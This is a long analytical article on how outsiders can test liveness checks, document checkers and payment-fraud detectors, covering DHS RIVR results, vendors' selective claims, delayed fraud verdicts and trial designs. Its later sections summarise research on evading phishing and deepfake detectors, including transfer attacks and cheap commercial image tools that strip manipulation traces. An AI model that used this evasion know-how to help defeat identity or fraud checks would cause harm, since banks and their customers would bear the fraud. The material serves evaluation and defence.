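The liveness track had six "active" and 12 "passive" systems. An active system interacts with the user in real time, often by asking for a blink or a turn of the head, while a passive one analyses an existing image or video. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems kept their BPCER within the 5% threshold, but only Paravision's met the threshold for attacks accepted. By Paravision's account, the next-best passive system accepted attacks eight times as often, which would be about 14% of them.

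Most passive products in the rally thus rejected few genuine users but let too many attackers through. Some might do better at a stricter setting, but the published rates cover only one setting per product, so a buyer can't tell a poor detector from a good one that its vendor tuned for convenience.

The table shows the three systems with the strongest results. The last two columns apply their error rates to a hypothetical 10,000 attempts, 100 of them attacks.

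| System | APCER | BPCER | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2 | 50 |
| IDEMIA Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 3 | 475 |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | 0 | 594 |

Identy.io's system was the only one of the 18 to accept no attacks, but it missed the BPCER threshold by one percentage point. Taking the figures at face value, a bank that chose it over Paravision's would turn away about 320 more genuine users for each extra attack it stopped. That could be worthwhile for large transfers but probably not for opening a basic account. If attacks were ten times rarer, the bank would turn away over 3,000 more genuine users for each extra attack it stopped.

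The comparison isn't quite fair to the active systems. Volunteers testing them had to complete the whole process on a phone, and any problem along the way could count against the product, whereas the passive systems received finished images. Paravision also advertises that its system is about ten times faster than the best active one. Its figure of 2.3 seconds is the time the software takes to process an image, while the active system's 23 seconds is the average time for the whole transaction, including the user's part.

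In the earlier demonstration, four of 21 liveness detectors stopped every one of more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. In the rally, only one of 18 stopped every attack. The attacks may have become harder, or different products may have entered. Because both tests hid the names, outsiders can't follow a product from the first test to the second to find out why the results differ.

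The demonstration also found differences that a single average would hide. The median system accepted 2% of the printouts and screen replays, the simplest attacks, but one system accepted 88%. Active systems wrongly rejected 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. This difference matters especially to organizations such as pension funds.

### How several vendors won the same test

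The test had three tracks, several measures and two pass marks for each, so many entrants could report some success. On 5 March 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it was the only provider to meet all the thresholds for detecting presentation attacks. A week later Paravision announced that its passive system had met them too. The same day, IDEMIA Public Security revised its press release to limit its claim to *active* detection. According to an editor's note, the original was accurate when published. IDEMIA also claims first place in selfie matching, but gives neither an error rate nor its code in the results, so readers can't check the claim.

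*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) also discloses that the system exceeded the threshold for rejecting genuine users (BPCER) on iPhones, yet describes its false rejection rate as proof that security had not made the system less convenient. Identy.io had earlier scored 0% for both accepting attacks and rejecting genuine users when the commercial laboratory iBeta tested it under ISO/IEC 30107-3. Its product may have changed between the tests, but a buyer who relied on the iBeta result would have expected it to reject no genuine users. In the DHS rally, it rejected 6% of those with iPhones and 3.4% of those with Android phones.

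Aware, which entered both an active and a passive liveness detector, reported that the active one had blocked all class A and B attacks and the passive one all class C attacks. Both statements can be true and still mislead, because the passive detector accepted more attacks than the threshold allowed, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. If it blocked every attack in class C, the most difficult class, the attacks it accepted must have been easier ones.

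In the selfie track, five vendors could each say that they had met every goal. For one of them, Shufti, *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026) also reports 50 false matches in about 250,000 comparisons between similar-looking people and describes this as within "threshold and goal expectations". That rate is 0.02%, which is within the 0.05% threshold but twice the 0.01% goal. Paravision says that only three of the 16 systems met that goal.

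Incode's announcement about documents is the hardest to reconcile with the results. In February Incode (2026) had described the second track as a test of document authenticity and the third as the test of spoofing. After the document results came out, Incode said that the second track also covered liveness and injection attacks, and that its system had identified fraudulent documents at the rates the goals required. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the system accepted 13.79% of them, missing the threshold as well as the goal. Incode did meet two other goals, by processing nearly every image and rejecting only 0.6% of genuine cards, but banks buy document checkers mainly to catch counterfeits.

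Independent testing didn't prevent any of this, but it did make the vendors' claims checkable, which most of their own benchmarks don't. A reader who knows a product's code can look up all of its error rates, not just the headline one. However, only vendors with good results to advertise reveal their codes. Four companies have identified five of the 18 liveness detectors, and two have identified document checkers. The vendor whose document checker accepted counterfeits more often than genuine cards has stayed anonymous, so its customers presumably don't know about the result.

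### Poor light and different phones

In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse these systems perform in dim light than in a well-lit laboratory. The team, from SAIC's laboratory and the department, photographed 634 paid volunteers with the same three phone models in September 2024 and ran nine commercial passive systems on the pictures. Each vendor had set its system to reject about 1% of genuine users. The study used no attacks, so its results concern only false rejections.

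They counted a system as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone. Seven of the nine systems passed in office light when a staff member guided the volunteer and checked the picture. Four passed when volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, as real customers do. Only one passed in near darkness. One system that rejected nobody in office light rejected 66% of iPhone users in low light, but only 4% of those with the Samsung.

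To separate the effect of the conditions from that of the product and the phone, Howard and colleagues fitted a model of the probability *p* that a system wrongly rejects a genuine user:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + v_j + v_{j,k} + \beta_s$$

Here *β*₀ is the baseline for a typical system in office light, *v*ⱼ is the adjustment for product *j*, *v*ⱼ,ₖ is the adjustment for phone *k* used with that product, and *β*ₛ is the effect of the conditions. The estimate of *β*ₛ was 1.40 for low light, which multiplies the odds of an error by about four, and 0.70 for unsupervised capture, which doubles them. A typical system would therefore reject 1.4% of genuine users in office light, 2.8% when they took the picture themselves and 5.4% in low light. The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor.

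These false rejections can also weaken security. Nearly all of a bank's applicants are honest, and if many of them complain, the bank will be tempted to make the detector more lenient. If it does, the detector will accept more attacks in good light as well as bad, and the APCER from the test will no longer apply.

Howard and colleagues also explain that the department recruits volunteers because vendors may already have trained their systems on public collections of faces, but not on new pictures. Once taken, though, the new pictures are still a fixed test set, and attackers in the rally's tests of passive systems could not try again after seeing a rejection.

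### Deepfakes and the second rally

*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department expanded the programme in September 2026 to cover AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. It opened applications in stages for document checking, selfie matching and attack detection, along with a scheme for sharing deepfake data. In October it gave details of the second rally's benchmarks, which include deepfake detection. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the second rally has harder datasets, and that the department will repeat its tests regularly and plans to publish results with vendors' names in the third rally.

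Named results would let buyers see which products failed, but might discourage some vendors from entering. Regular tests would help with products that change every few weeks. Harder datasets make the results less comparable with those from 2025, unless the department also runs the new products on some of the old material.

A deepfake track fills the most obvious gap in the first rally, but what it measures will depend on how the fakes reach the product. If the department gives each detector a set of files, it will measure how well the detector recognises synthetic faces, much as academic researchers do. A bank's app can also check whether the video came from the phone's camera, and testing that defence requires attacking the app itself. Identy.io sells a product that controls the capture, but it rightly makes a similar point in its announcement, arguing that a system which only analyses finished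 images can't protect the process of capturing them.

Until there are results, claims about deepfakes that use the department's name need particular care. Microblink's press release on its document results ends with a company description that mentions "100 percent deepfake detection in DHS-powered testing". The release doesn't identify the test or give the number of deepfakes, and the document results are not evidence for the 100 percent figure.

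NIST is running a deepfake detection evaluation called GenAI Deepfakes 2026, and the British Home Office has been working on a framework for evaluating detectors since February 2026. Britain had already held a Deepfake Detection Challenge, in which teams trained detectors on a platform with about two million real and synthetic items. Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge* reports that it drew 17 submissions. A few were promising enough to advance to benchmark testing and user trials, including those from the engineering firm Frazer-Nash, the audio specialists Oxford Wave, the University of Southampton and the software company Naimuri.

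The challenge was a way to find and develop prototypes, so selection for the next stage doesn't establish a detection rate, and it isn't evidence about products that never entered. One lesson from the challenge was that detectors work best when their training data resemble the cases they are used on.

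## Why is fraud detection so hard to test from outside?

Outside testers can't tell for certain which payments are fraudulent, because that depends on who made the payment and what they believed they were paying for. Only the customer and the companies that handled the payment have that information. Nor can outsiders easily stage fraudulent payments themselves, the way a laboratory testing face checks can make its own masks and so know which users are impostors. Most published figures on fraud detectors therefore come from their sellers, who seldom explain what they compared the product with.

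### What the sellers' figures assume

On 1 September, Visa (2026) announced a new version of A2A Protect, which scores transfers between bank accounts. Visa credits the product with reducing "over 50% more fraud", cutting unnecessary alerts by over 40% and raising fraud detection by 75% in its first six months of use. It doesn't give a baseline for any of these figures, so the 50% could be a comparison with a bank's old rules, an earlier Visa product or having no fraud detection.

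Stripe's figures have a similar gap. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch) reports that the company's detector reduced "suspected fraud" by 71% over five months for businesses that accept Klarna, PayPal and two similar services. If the comparison is with earlier months, it assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed the same. Visa (2025) reported an increase as a success: it blocked 144% more suspected fraud over the Black Friday weekend than a year before. A fall or rise in suspected fraud means little unless the reader knows how many attacks there were and how many of the suspicions were right.

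Pay.UK, the not-for-profit operator of Britain's interbank payment systems, ran a pilot in which it gave Visa, Featurespace and Synectics Solutions past payments from several banks. Each company built its own detector. *Pay.UK’s Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud* reports an average "uplift" of 40%, with five false alarms for each fraud found.

The vendors were looking for fraud that the banks' own systems had missed, so this doesn't mean that banks would catch 40% more fraud. Featurespace found 43% of the missed fraud by value, and put the overall gain at 5% to 15%, depending on the bank. If those are relative increases, the banks were already stopping about 74% to 90% of fraud by value. Visa found 54% of the missed fraud and advertises this on a product page as a "54%+ improvement in fraud detection". For a bank that already stops 80% of its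 fraud, catching 54% of the rest would raise the detection rate to about 91%, an improvement of 13.5%.

The reported amounts grew in a similar way. Financial IT's *Featurespace's Pilot with Pay.UK Again Demonstrates the Potential for National Payments Systems* (2024) puts Featurespace's result within the pilot data at £138.7 million. Featurespace estimates £279 million for the whole network, 43% of the £648 million Britain lost to two kinds of fraud in 2022. Visa (2024) forecasts savings of up to £330 million a year in authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks customers into sending money themselves. Those scams cost £459.7 million in 2023, and 54% of that is only £248 million. Visa's figure matches 54% of a larger total that also includes unauthorised remote banking fraud.

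Both forecasts assume that every flagged payment would have been stopped and that the criminal would not have tried again. Featurespace also ran a newer model on the pilot data after the pilot ended, and its share of missed fraud rose from 43% to 56%. A fairer test would have used payments the company had not already worked with.

### Private data and late verdicts

Banks can't simply publish payment records, because that would expose their customers and could show criminals what the bank looks for. They can share records under agreement. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017), for example, used 900 million transactions that the Spanish bank BBVA shared this way. But the bank still decides what outsiders see.

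*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes a three-month test of Daredevil, which uses a phone's camera to verify a customer's payment card, but readers can't tell what share of frauds it caught. The live app used in the test sent Daredevil 12,474 suspicious payments, of which it passed 7,612 and blocked 4,862. Only 12 of the passed payments led to chargebacks, disputes in which the bank takes the money back from the seller. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 0.16%, but that figure is the share of passed payments that turned out to be fraudulent, not the share of frauds that Daredevil missed. Daredevil caught 99.8% of the frauds if all 4,862 blocked payments were fraudulent, but only half if 12 of them were. The app did not share its data on false alarms, so readers can't narrow the range. The paper also acknowledges that some victims may never have reported the fraud.

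Testers find out late whether a payment that went through was fraudulent. *ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes business deposits that customers can withdraw the next working day, although a domestic cheque can take five working days to clear and a foreign one thirty days. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). A test that ends early and counts every undisputed payment as honest will make the product look better than it is. If half of the disputes have yet to arrive, the test will count half of the missed frauds as correct decisions.

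Companies try to fill the gap by watching for changes in incoming payments. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 online payments from a public dataset, altering some of them and hiding the fraud verdicts for 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected every change in how the payments looked, but they detected nothing when the payments looked the same and only which ones were fraudulent had changed, as happens when a thief learns to imitate ordinary customers.

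Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no method can avoid this problem without further assumptions. Suppose two banks have identical records up to today, and neither has received any verdicts on today's payments. At one bank, every payment the detector approved today is honest, and at the other, every one is fraudulent. Any method that uses only the records must give both banks the same answer, so it can't be right about both. A tester therefore has to assume some limit on how fast fraud changes, and no amount of past data can prove that assumption.

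Statistical corrections help only in part. For payments not yet confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate, Prati and de Faria use the detector's own estimate of how likely each is to be fraudulent. This recovered the true detection rate in some real datasets, but only partly corrected the precision and the false alarm rate. Because the method depends on estimates from the detector being tested, an overconfident detector will bias the result.

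### What a blocked payment hides

A bank's records show many of its missed frauds, because customers dispute those payments. They show few of its false alarms, because an honest customer whose payment is refused has no charge to dispute and may just pay with another card instead of complaining.

This also distorts tests of a replacement product. The 16,140 Coinbase payments that Tan and colleagues used had all passed the company's earlier checks, so the data contain none of the frauds that those checks stopped. Testing a new detector on such payments can't show whether it would catch those easy frauds or approve honest customers whom the old system turned away, and approving those customers may be the main reason to buy it.

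Insurers usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that this can teach them the wrong characteristics of fraud. If a model gives a new kind of fraud a low score, nobody investigates it, and the insurer goes on treating those claims as honest.

### Fraud that moves elsewhere

A bank's losses can fall because criminals have moved to another bank or another method. Visa (2026) recorded a 16% fall in losses from enumeration, in which criminals guess card details by trying many combinations, and a 9.6% fall in fraud involving the digital card numbers stored on phones, in its threats report on the second half of 2025. It also identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scams. Visa's explanation is that better network defences are pushing criminals away from infrastructure and toward people (Payment Expert,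 2026).

Scams might have grown anyway, so these figures don't prove that one caused the other. But if Visa is right, some of the money saved on card fraud has reappeared as losses to scams, and a test confined to card fraud would count the savings but not those losses. The bank that bought the detector may still be satisfied, but a regulator who wants to know whether the public loses less money also needs figures from other banks and other kinds of payment.

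### Replaying past payments in order

The cheapest of the better designs gives a detector old payments in the order they happened and hides the verdict on each one until the date the bank would have learned it. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) applies a simple form of this to 21 days of simulated payments. The researchers trained a model on the first seven days, left the next seven for verdicts to arrive, and tested it on the last seven. They also removed payments by customers whose fraud had already come to light. A random split could have let the model learn from later frauds how to catch earlier ones.

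Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of real payments in weekly steps, with a two-week wait for fraud verdicts. In their full system, a language model scores payments and a set of rules adjusts the borderline cases. They compared it with a conventional model called CatBoost. The table gives the full system's advantage in percentage points.

| Comparison | Detection rate | Detection rate by value | Precision |
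|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost trained once, blocking 5% of payments | +12.3 | +11.7 | +4.5 |
| CatBoost trained once, blocking as many payments as the new system | +8.2 | +7.3 | +6.8 |
| CatBoost retrained monthly, blocking as many payments as the new system | +3.7 | +1.9 | +3.1 |

The new system blocked 6.08% of payments, so it had more chances to catch fraud in the first comparison. Most of its advantage disappeared against a rival system that could block as many payments and learn from recent fraud. The remaining 3.7 points could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −2.8 to 10.4. A seller could truthfully advertise the first row, but a buyer who already retrains a model every month would learn little from it.

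In the eighth week of the replay, 206 of the 235 frauds belonged to one sudden, coordinated burst of small payments. The new system caught 24 percentage points more of them than the retrained CatBoost did when both blocked the same number of payments overall. Verdicts on the burst arrived only after the replay had ended, so the system hadn't learned from them. This was one burst at one company, but an average over nine weeks can hide such an event.

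A recording doesn't change in response to the new detector, though. When the detector marked a payment to be blocked, the payment still appeared in the customer's later history as if it had gone through. The recording also lacks any new attempts a blocked thief might have made.

### Running a product silently

A bank can also run a new detector on live payments while the current product still makes the decisions. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. It shows whether the new detector can respond in time and cope with missing data. It also makes cheating harder, because an outside tester can lock away the detector's scores before anyone knows which payments were fraudulent.

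Once the verdicts arrive, the tester can compare the two products on every payment that the current one allowed. If the new detector flagged 400 of these and 100 turned out to be fraudulent, it would have stopped 100 more frauds but raised 300 more false alarms. The tester learns much less about the payments that only the current product flagged, because the bank blocked them. This makes it hard to tell whether the new detector was right to let them through. Criminals also have no reason to adapt to a detector that never stops them, so its results may get worse once it starts blocking payments.

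### Letting a random share of flagged payments through

A bank can find out what a detector wrongly blocks by approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise refuse. Stripe has discussed this publicly for over a decade. In the 2015 talk *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat explained that adding randomness to live decisions lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and collect unbiased data for training the next one.

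Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a month. Its detector flags 10,000 and allows 990,000, of which 1,000 later prove fraudulent. From these figures alone, the false alarm rate could be anything from 0 to 1.0% and the detection rate anything from 0 to 91%.

Now suppose the bank releases a random 5% of the flagged payments, 500 in all, and waits for the verdicts. It finds that 350 were honest and 150 fraudulent. Each released payment stands for 20 flagged ones, so the bank can estimate that about 7,000 of the 10,000 were honest and 3,000 were fraudulent. Then

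$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{7{,}000}{7{,}000 + 989{,}000} = 0.70\% \qquad \text{detection rate} = \frac{3{,}000}{3{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 75\%$$

The estimated false alarm rate varies with which 500 payments the bank happens to release, but not by much here. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.66% to 0.74%. Even with random release, frauds that nobody reports still count as honest payments.

The bank needn't release every payment with the same probability. If it releases flagged payment *i* with probability *r*ᵢ, it can estimate the number of honest payments among those flagged as

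$$\hat{N}_{\text{honest}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{released and honest}} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

If every payment has a 5% chance of release, this gives 350 / 0.05 = 7,000, as before. A bank can release the most suspicious payments less often, which lowers the cost but makes the estimate less certain, because a few released payments then represent many others. Any payment with no chance of release is left out of the estimate, so a bank that never releases payments above $500 learns nothing about its false alarms on those payments.

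In this example the bank knowingly lets 150 frauds through. At an average of $100 each, they cost $15,000, minus whatever the bank earns on the 350 honest payments it would otherwise have refused. The bank should also make the random choice once per card, not once per payment. Otherwise a thief who tries the same stolen card 20 times could expect one attempt to succeed.

The ethical problem depends on who bears the loss. For a small card payment, the bank can promise to refund the cardholder and the shop, leaving little harm beyond the inconvenience. A transfer to a scammer may contain someone's savings. According to figures cited in Visa's 2024 case study, banks reimburse four in five victims of these scams, and a third of British victims say their mental health suffered. Releasing such payments to take a measurement would be hard to defend, even with a guaranteed refund.

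A bank can hold a random sample of payments and have staff investigate them. Deng simulated such checks on three public datasets, two of card and online payments and one of cryptocurrency. Software could safely make 84%, 67% and 81% of the decisions, but staff still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases. Some of those reviews checked decisions that the software could have made alone. Checking too few cases delayed automation because the bank took longer to gather enough evidence, while checking too many gave staff excessive work. Investigators also make mistakes, since a customer under a scammer's influence may insist that a payment is genuine.

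### Randomising customers or branches

Random release measures a detector's errors but not whether the bank and its customers end up better off. To find out, a bank could randomly assign customers to the new product or the current one, and compare total fraud losses, refused payments and closed accounts after the verdicts have arrived. This raises fewer ethical objections than random release because, as long as the new product isn't worse, no customer gets less protection than before. Neither Visa's nor Stripe's announcement describes such a trial.

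The bank should assign each customer, rather than each payment, to one product, so that a thief's second attempt on a customer meets the same detector as the first. Even then, criminals blocked in one group may move to the other and distort the result. Suppose two equal groups would each suffer 100 frauds under the current product. The new product stops 40 frauds in its group, but the criminals commit 20 more against the other group. The bank counts 60 frauds in the new product's group and 120 in the other, and concludes that the new product halves fraud, although the total has fallen only 10%, from 200 to 180.

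Assigning the product to whole branches or regions helps if criminals work locally. The bank can also give the product to 10% of customers in some regions and 90% in others, then check whether customers without it suffer more fraud where most of their neighbours have the product. But online criminals don't care which branch holds an account, and they may move to another bank. Only someone who can see payments across banks, such as a national payment operator, could measure that movement.

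### Public datasets and synthetic payments

Since real payment records are hard to obtain, most outside researchers use a few public datasets or generate their own. In 2022, researchers at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai released Bank Account Fraud, six sets of one million synthetic bank account applications each, generated from a real bank's records. It gave researchers a large shared dataset with patterns that change over time, and Deng still uses it as a stress test. But it covers application fraud, not payment fraud, and a detector that does well on it has learned the patterns the generator preserved.

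*Project Hertha*, a June 2025 report by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether a payment system's data on transfers between all banks could help each bank find criminals. The project created 1.8 million artificial accounts and 308 million transactions to simulate a year of British payments, then added 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten types. It trained its models on seven of the types using the first nine months of data and tested them on all ten using the last three. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

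| Criminal accounts found | Bank alone | Payment system alone | Bank using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The overall gain is five percentage points, which the BIS Innovation Hub also gives as 12% more criminal accounts found. The design is better than most vendors' because it has a stated baseline, holds the number of flags constant and keeps some types of scheme out of the training data. But the project built the baseline model itself rather than using a real bank's system. Experts also wrote the criminal schemes, so a "new" scheme is one the model hasn't seen, not one that criminals devised in response to it. The data contain no business accounts, and the schemes involve money laundering, which often follows fraud but is a different crime.

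Even bank employees sometimes report results only from synthetic data. Xu and colleagues work at the Royal Bank of Canada, but they tested their cheque fraud detector on artificial deposits. Under ordinary conditions it performed about as well as a standard model. After they changed the fraud patterns, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 83.8%, compared with 82.8% for the standard model. They had also used test set results to choose the weight of each part of the detector, which could by itself explain a difference that small.

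Synthetic payments are useful for studying a bank's procedures. *PixSim* (2026), an open simulator of instant payments, can repeat the same month with the same scoring model and change only how the bank responds to the scores, which no bank could do with a real month. The simulated loss share ranged from 12% to 40% depending on that response alone. A tester can also use synthetic data to check a method, for instance by confirming that random release recovers a false alarm rate set in advance. But a real product's false alarm rate depends on the unusual things honest people do, such as buying three phones abroad at midnight, and a simulator includes only the ones its designers thought of or found in their data.

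## How should a test treat attackers who adapt?

A test should give attackers a budget and record how often they succeed as they spend it. In a fixed test set, every attack is a first attempt by someone who has learned nothing about the product. Researchers have often evaded detectors, but they seldom report what the attack would cost a criminal.

### Why a fixed test overstates protection

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the fakes in a test set. If a criminal can make *k* attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is

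$$1 - 0.99^k$$

After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 63%. The real chance will be lower if the product locks the criminal out after a few failures, or if the attempts are so alike that the detector catches them all. It will be higher if the criminal learns from each failure.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measured how quickly protection falls as attackers spend more. They trained four common types of model on a public collection of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. On sites held back for testing, the models were 92.7% to 96.5% accurate, with an AUC of at least 0.979. The researchers then took 300 phishing sites that all four models had caught and calculated the cheapest changes that would make each model accept them. A change that a criminal could make within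 a day cost one unit, and one that took several weeks cost four. If *m* is the lowest cost of evasion for a site, the share of sites that a model still catches at budget *B* is

$$S(B) = \Pr(m > B)$$

The median cost of evading detection was only 2 for all four models, including the most and least accurate. When attackers had a budget of 2, the models still caught roughly a quarter of the sites, but with a budget of 4 they caught almost none. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on the type of model than on how cheaply a criminal can change the features the model relies on.

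They also tried using only eight features, most of them slow to change, and assumed that the criminal had no time to complete the slowest changes. Three of the models then caught 17% to 19% of the sites whatever the criminal did within the budget limit of 18. But their ordinary accuracy fell to about 90%, so a fixed test would have ranked these versions lower.

The exact costs shouldn't be taken literally, because the researchers assigned them, the collection of websites dates from 2015, and the changes were made to a list of features rather than to working pages. The calculation also assumes the attacker finds the lowest-cost changes. When the researchers limited the attacker to 50 tries, one model caught 30% of the sites at a budget of 2, compared with 22% when the attacker always found the best changes.

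A more varied test set doesn't show how a detector performs against attackers who adapt. *SoK* (2025), a study of phishing written by language models, compares five academic and five industrial detectors on messages produced in several ways. The comparison can show which kinds of writing a detector misses, but the messages come from existing datasets, so nobody rewrites one after a detector catches it.

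### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker that a test is meant to represent. It should state the attacker's goal, knowledge of the product, number of tries, feedback, money and time.

Researchers call a test "white-box" if the attacker has a complete copy of the detector and "black-box" if the attacker sees little or nothing beyond its answers. Keeping the detector secret helps, but sometimes only a little. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks on models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, in which the attackers saw only the models' answers. The models misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the altered inputs, respectively. The researchers had set up these models in their own accounts, so the results aren't error rates for fraud or deepfake products.

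Products differ in how much feedback they give attackers. A payment page approves or declines within seconds, while a mail filter may quarantine a message without telling the sender. Facebook's spam detection has several layers and doesn't react immediately, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). An attacker must get past all the layers and can't easily tell which one caught a failed attempt. A test that returned an exact score after every try would make such a product look weaker than it is.

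Time can matter as much as money to an attacker. Allagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which half of phishing campaigns lasted less than 21 hours and 95% ended within three days. A weakness that takes a month to find is therefore of little use to most phishing crews, though it might be worth finding for someone planning a single large theft.

The values below are illustrative, and a tester should replace them with figures from recent cases.

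| | Phishing crew | Payment fraudster | Deepfake caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Staff passwords at one company | Goods bought with stolen cards | One large transfer |
| Knowledge | Which mail filter the company uses | How fraud checks generally work | Which detector the company uses, and a trial account for it |
| Live tries | 20 versions of a message | 3 payments on each of 200 cards | 3 calls |
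| Feedback | Whether anyone responds, within hours | Approved or declined, within seconds | Whether the employee goes along with the request |
| Money | $500 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Time | 3 days | 2 weeks | 1 month |

The deepfake caller has the fewest live tries but can practise beforehand on the trial account, so the threat model should count practice tries separately from live ones. A vendor that checks who its customers are, or limits what a trial account reveals, makes practice harder, and the test should give it credit for that.

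### Attacks that transfer from other detectors

A criminal without access to a product can practise on other detectors and hope the result also fools the target. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, studied how often this succeeds. They built 60 detectors that differed in design, preliminary training and the fakes used to train them. Using two attack methods, they altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector in turn, then tested every altered image on the other 59.

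Both methods fooled the detector they were aimed at more than 99% of the time. Against the other detectors, their average success rates were only 7.21% and 19.52%. A buyer who saw these averages might conclude that keeping a detector secret makes it fairly safe.

The averages are misleading because attacks made with different source detectors can fool the same target on different fakes. If ten sources each produce attacks that work on a different tenth of the images, the average success rate is 10%, but the attacker has a working version of every image. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted a fake as successful if any of its altered versions fooled the target. By that measure, the mean success rate was 96.37%, or 64.48% when they excluded sources that shared the target's design or were trained on all of the target's training fakes.

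The 64.48% is an upper limit for these sources, because it is based on the best version of each image, chosen after the results are known. A criminal would have to submit the versions one by one to see which got through. The study's design implies 60 to 80 versions of each image in this comparison. A caller with three live tries and no practice would probably do much worse than 64%, while someone with unlimited use of a trial account might come close. The detectors were also research models, with a mean AUC of 0.753 on a mixture of fakes even before the attack, so the percentages may not apply to commercial products.

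*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark based on this kind of attack. It contains 216,000 images, some AI-generated and some genuine, altered to mislead seven detectors at once. The researchers tested part of it on five recent detectors that had not been used to make the images. At the middle of three strengths of alteration, the best detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.34, and the least affected detector's fell from 0.70 to 0.56.

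They also ran a small test of two commercial services on 50 AI-generated images, before and after alteration. Sightengine identified 33 of the originals as AI-generated but none of the altered versions. Hive identified 30 originals and 22 altered versions. Both services correctly classified all 50 genuine images. Sightengine's drop is striking even with so few images, but Hive's is too small to measure precisely with this sample.

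According to Eddoubi and colleagues, a detector that fails on their RAID benchmark is probably weak against deliberate attacks, but one that passes may still fail against an attack aimed at it specifically. RAID is also a fixed test set with public images, so vendors can train on them.

### Attacks with ordinary image tools

Criminals may not need such specialised methods. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 100 deepfake images through three commercial image tools that anyone can use for $0.07 to $0.20 per image. They then tested five deepfake detectors, including a commercial product from Hive, and three general detectors of AI-generated images. They set each detector's threshold using 1,000 genuine photographs. The table shows the share of images flagged, with ranges covering the different tools and instructions.

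| Detector and false alarm rate | Original deepfakes | After the image tools |
|---|---|---|
| Five deepfake detectors (average), 1% | 66% | 0–6% |
| Five deepfake detectors (average), 10% | 82% | 3–32% |
| Hive's detector of AI-generated images, 1% | 0% | 2–51% |
| Hive's detector of AI-generated images, 10% | 18% | 63–94% |

The tools removed signs of face manipulation but added signs of AI generation. A product that checked for both would catch more of the altered images than the deepfake detectors alone. To catch most of them, though, it would have to flag one in ten genuine photographs, which is more false alarms than most banks could accept.

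The researchers also checked the images with a commercial face-matching service, and those from one tool matched the original face less often. An altered selfie that passes the deepfake detector but no longer resembles the photo on the identity card wouldn't open a bank account. Kim and colleagues tested the detectors separately, so their figures don't show how often the altered images would pass a complete identity check.

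All three studies altered the images without using any feedback from the detector under test. An attacker who could see the detector's outputs might do better.

### Do criminals use laboratory methods?

Many people who run detection systems doubt that criminals attack those systems the way researchers do. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients, which are calculations of how a model's score changes when its input changes. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 for which a security company's detector had given uncertain results. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small sample of the rest used tricks that security researchers had known for decades.

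*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for systems that detect network intruders, where outsiders normally can't see the model's answers. Laboratory attacks can also be fragile. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested four attack methods on a general image classifier and then compressed the altered images, as websites routinely do. Only 1.3% to 18.7% of the images kept essentially their full effect. Compression also weakened RAID's images against several detectors.

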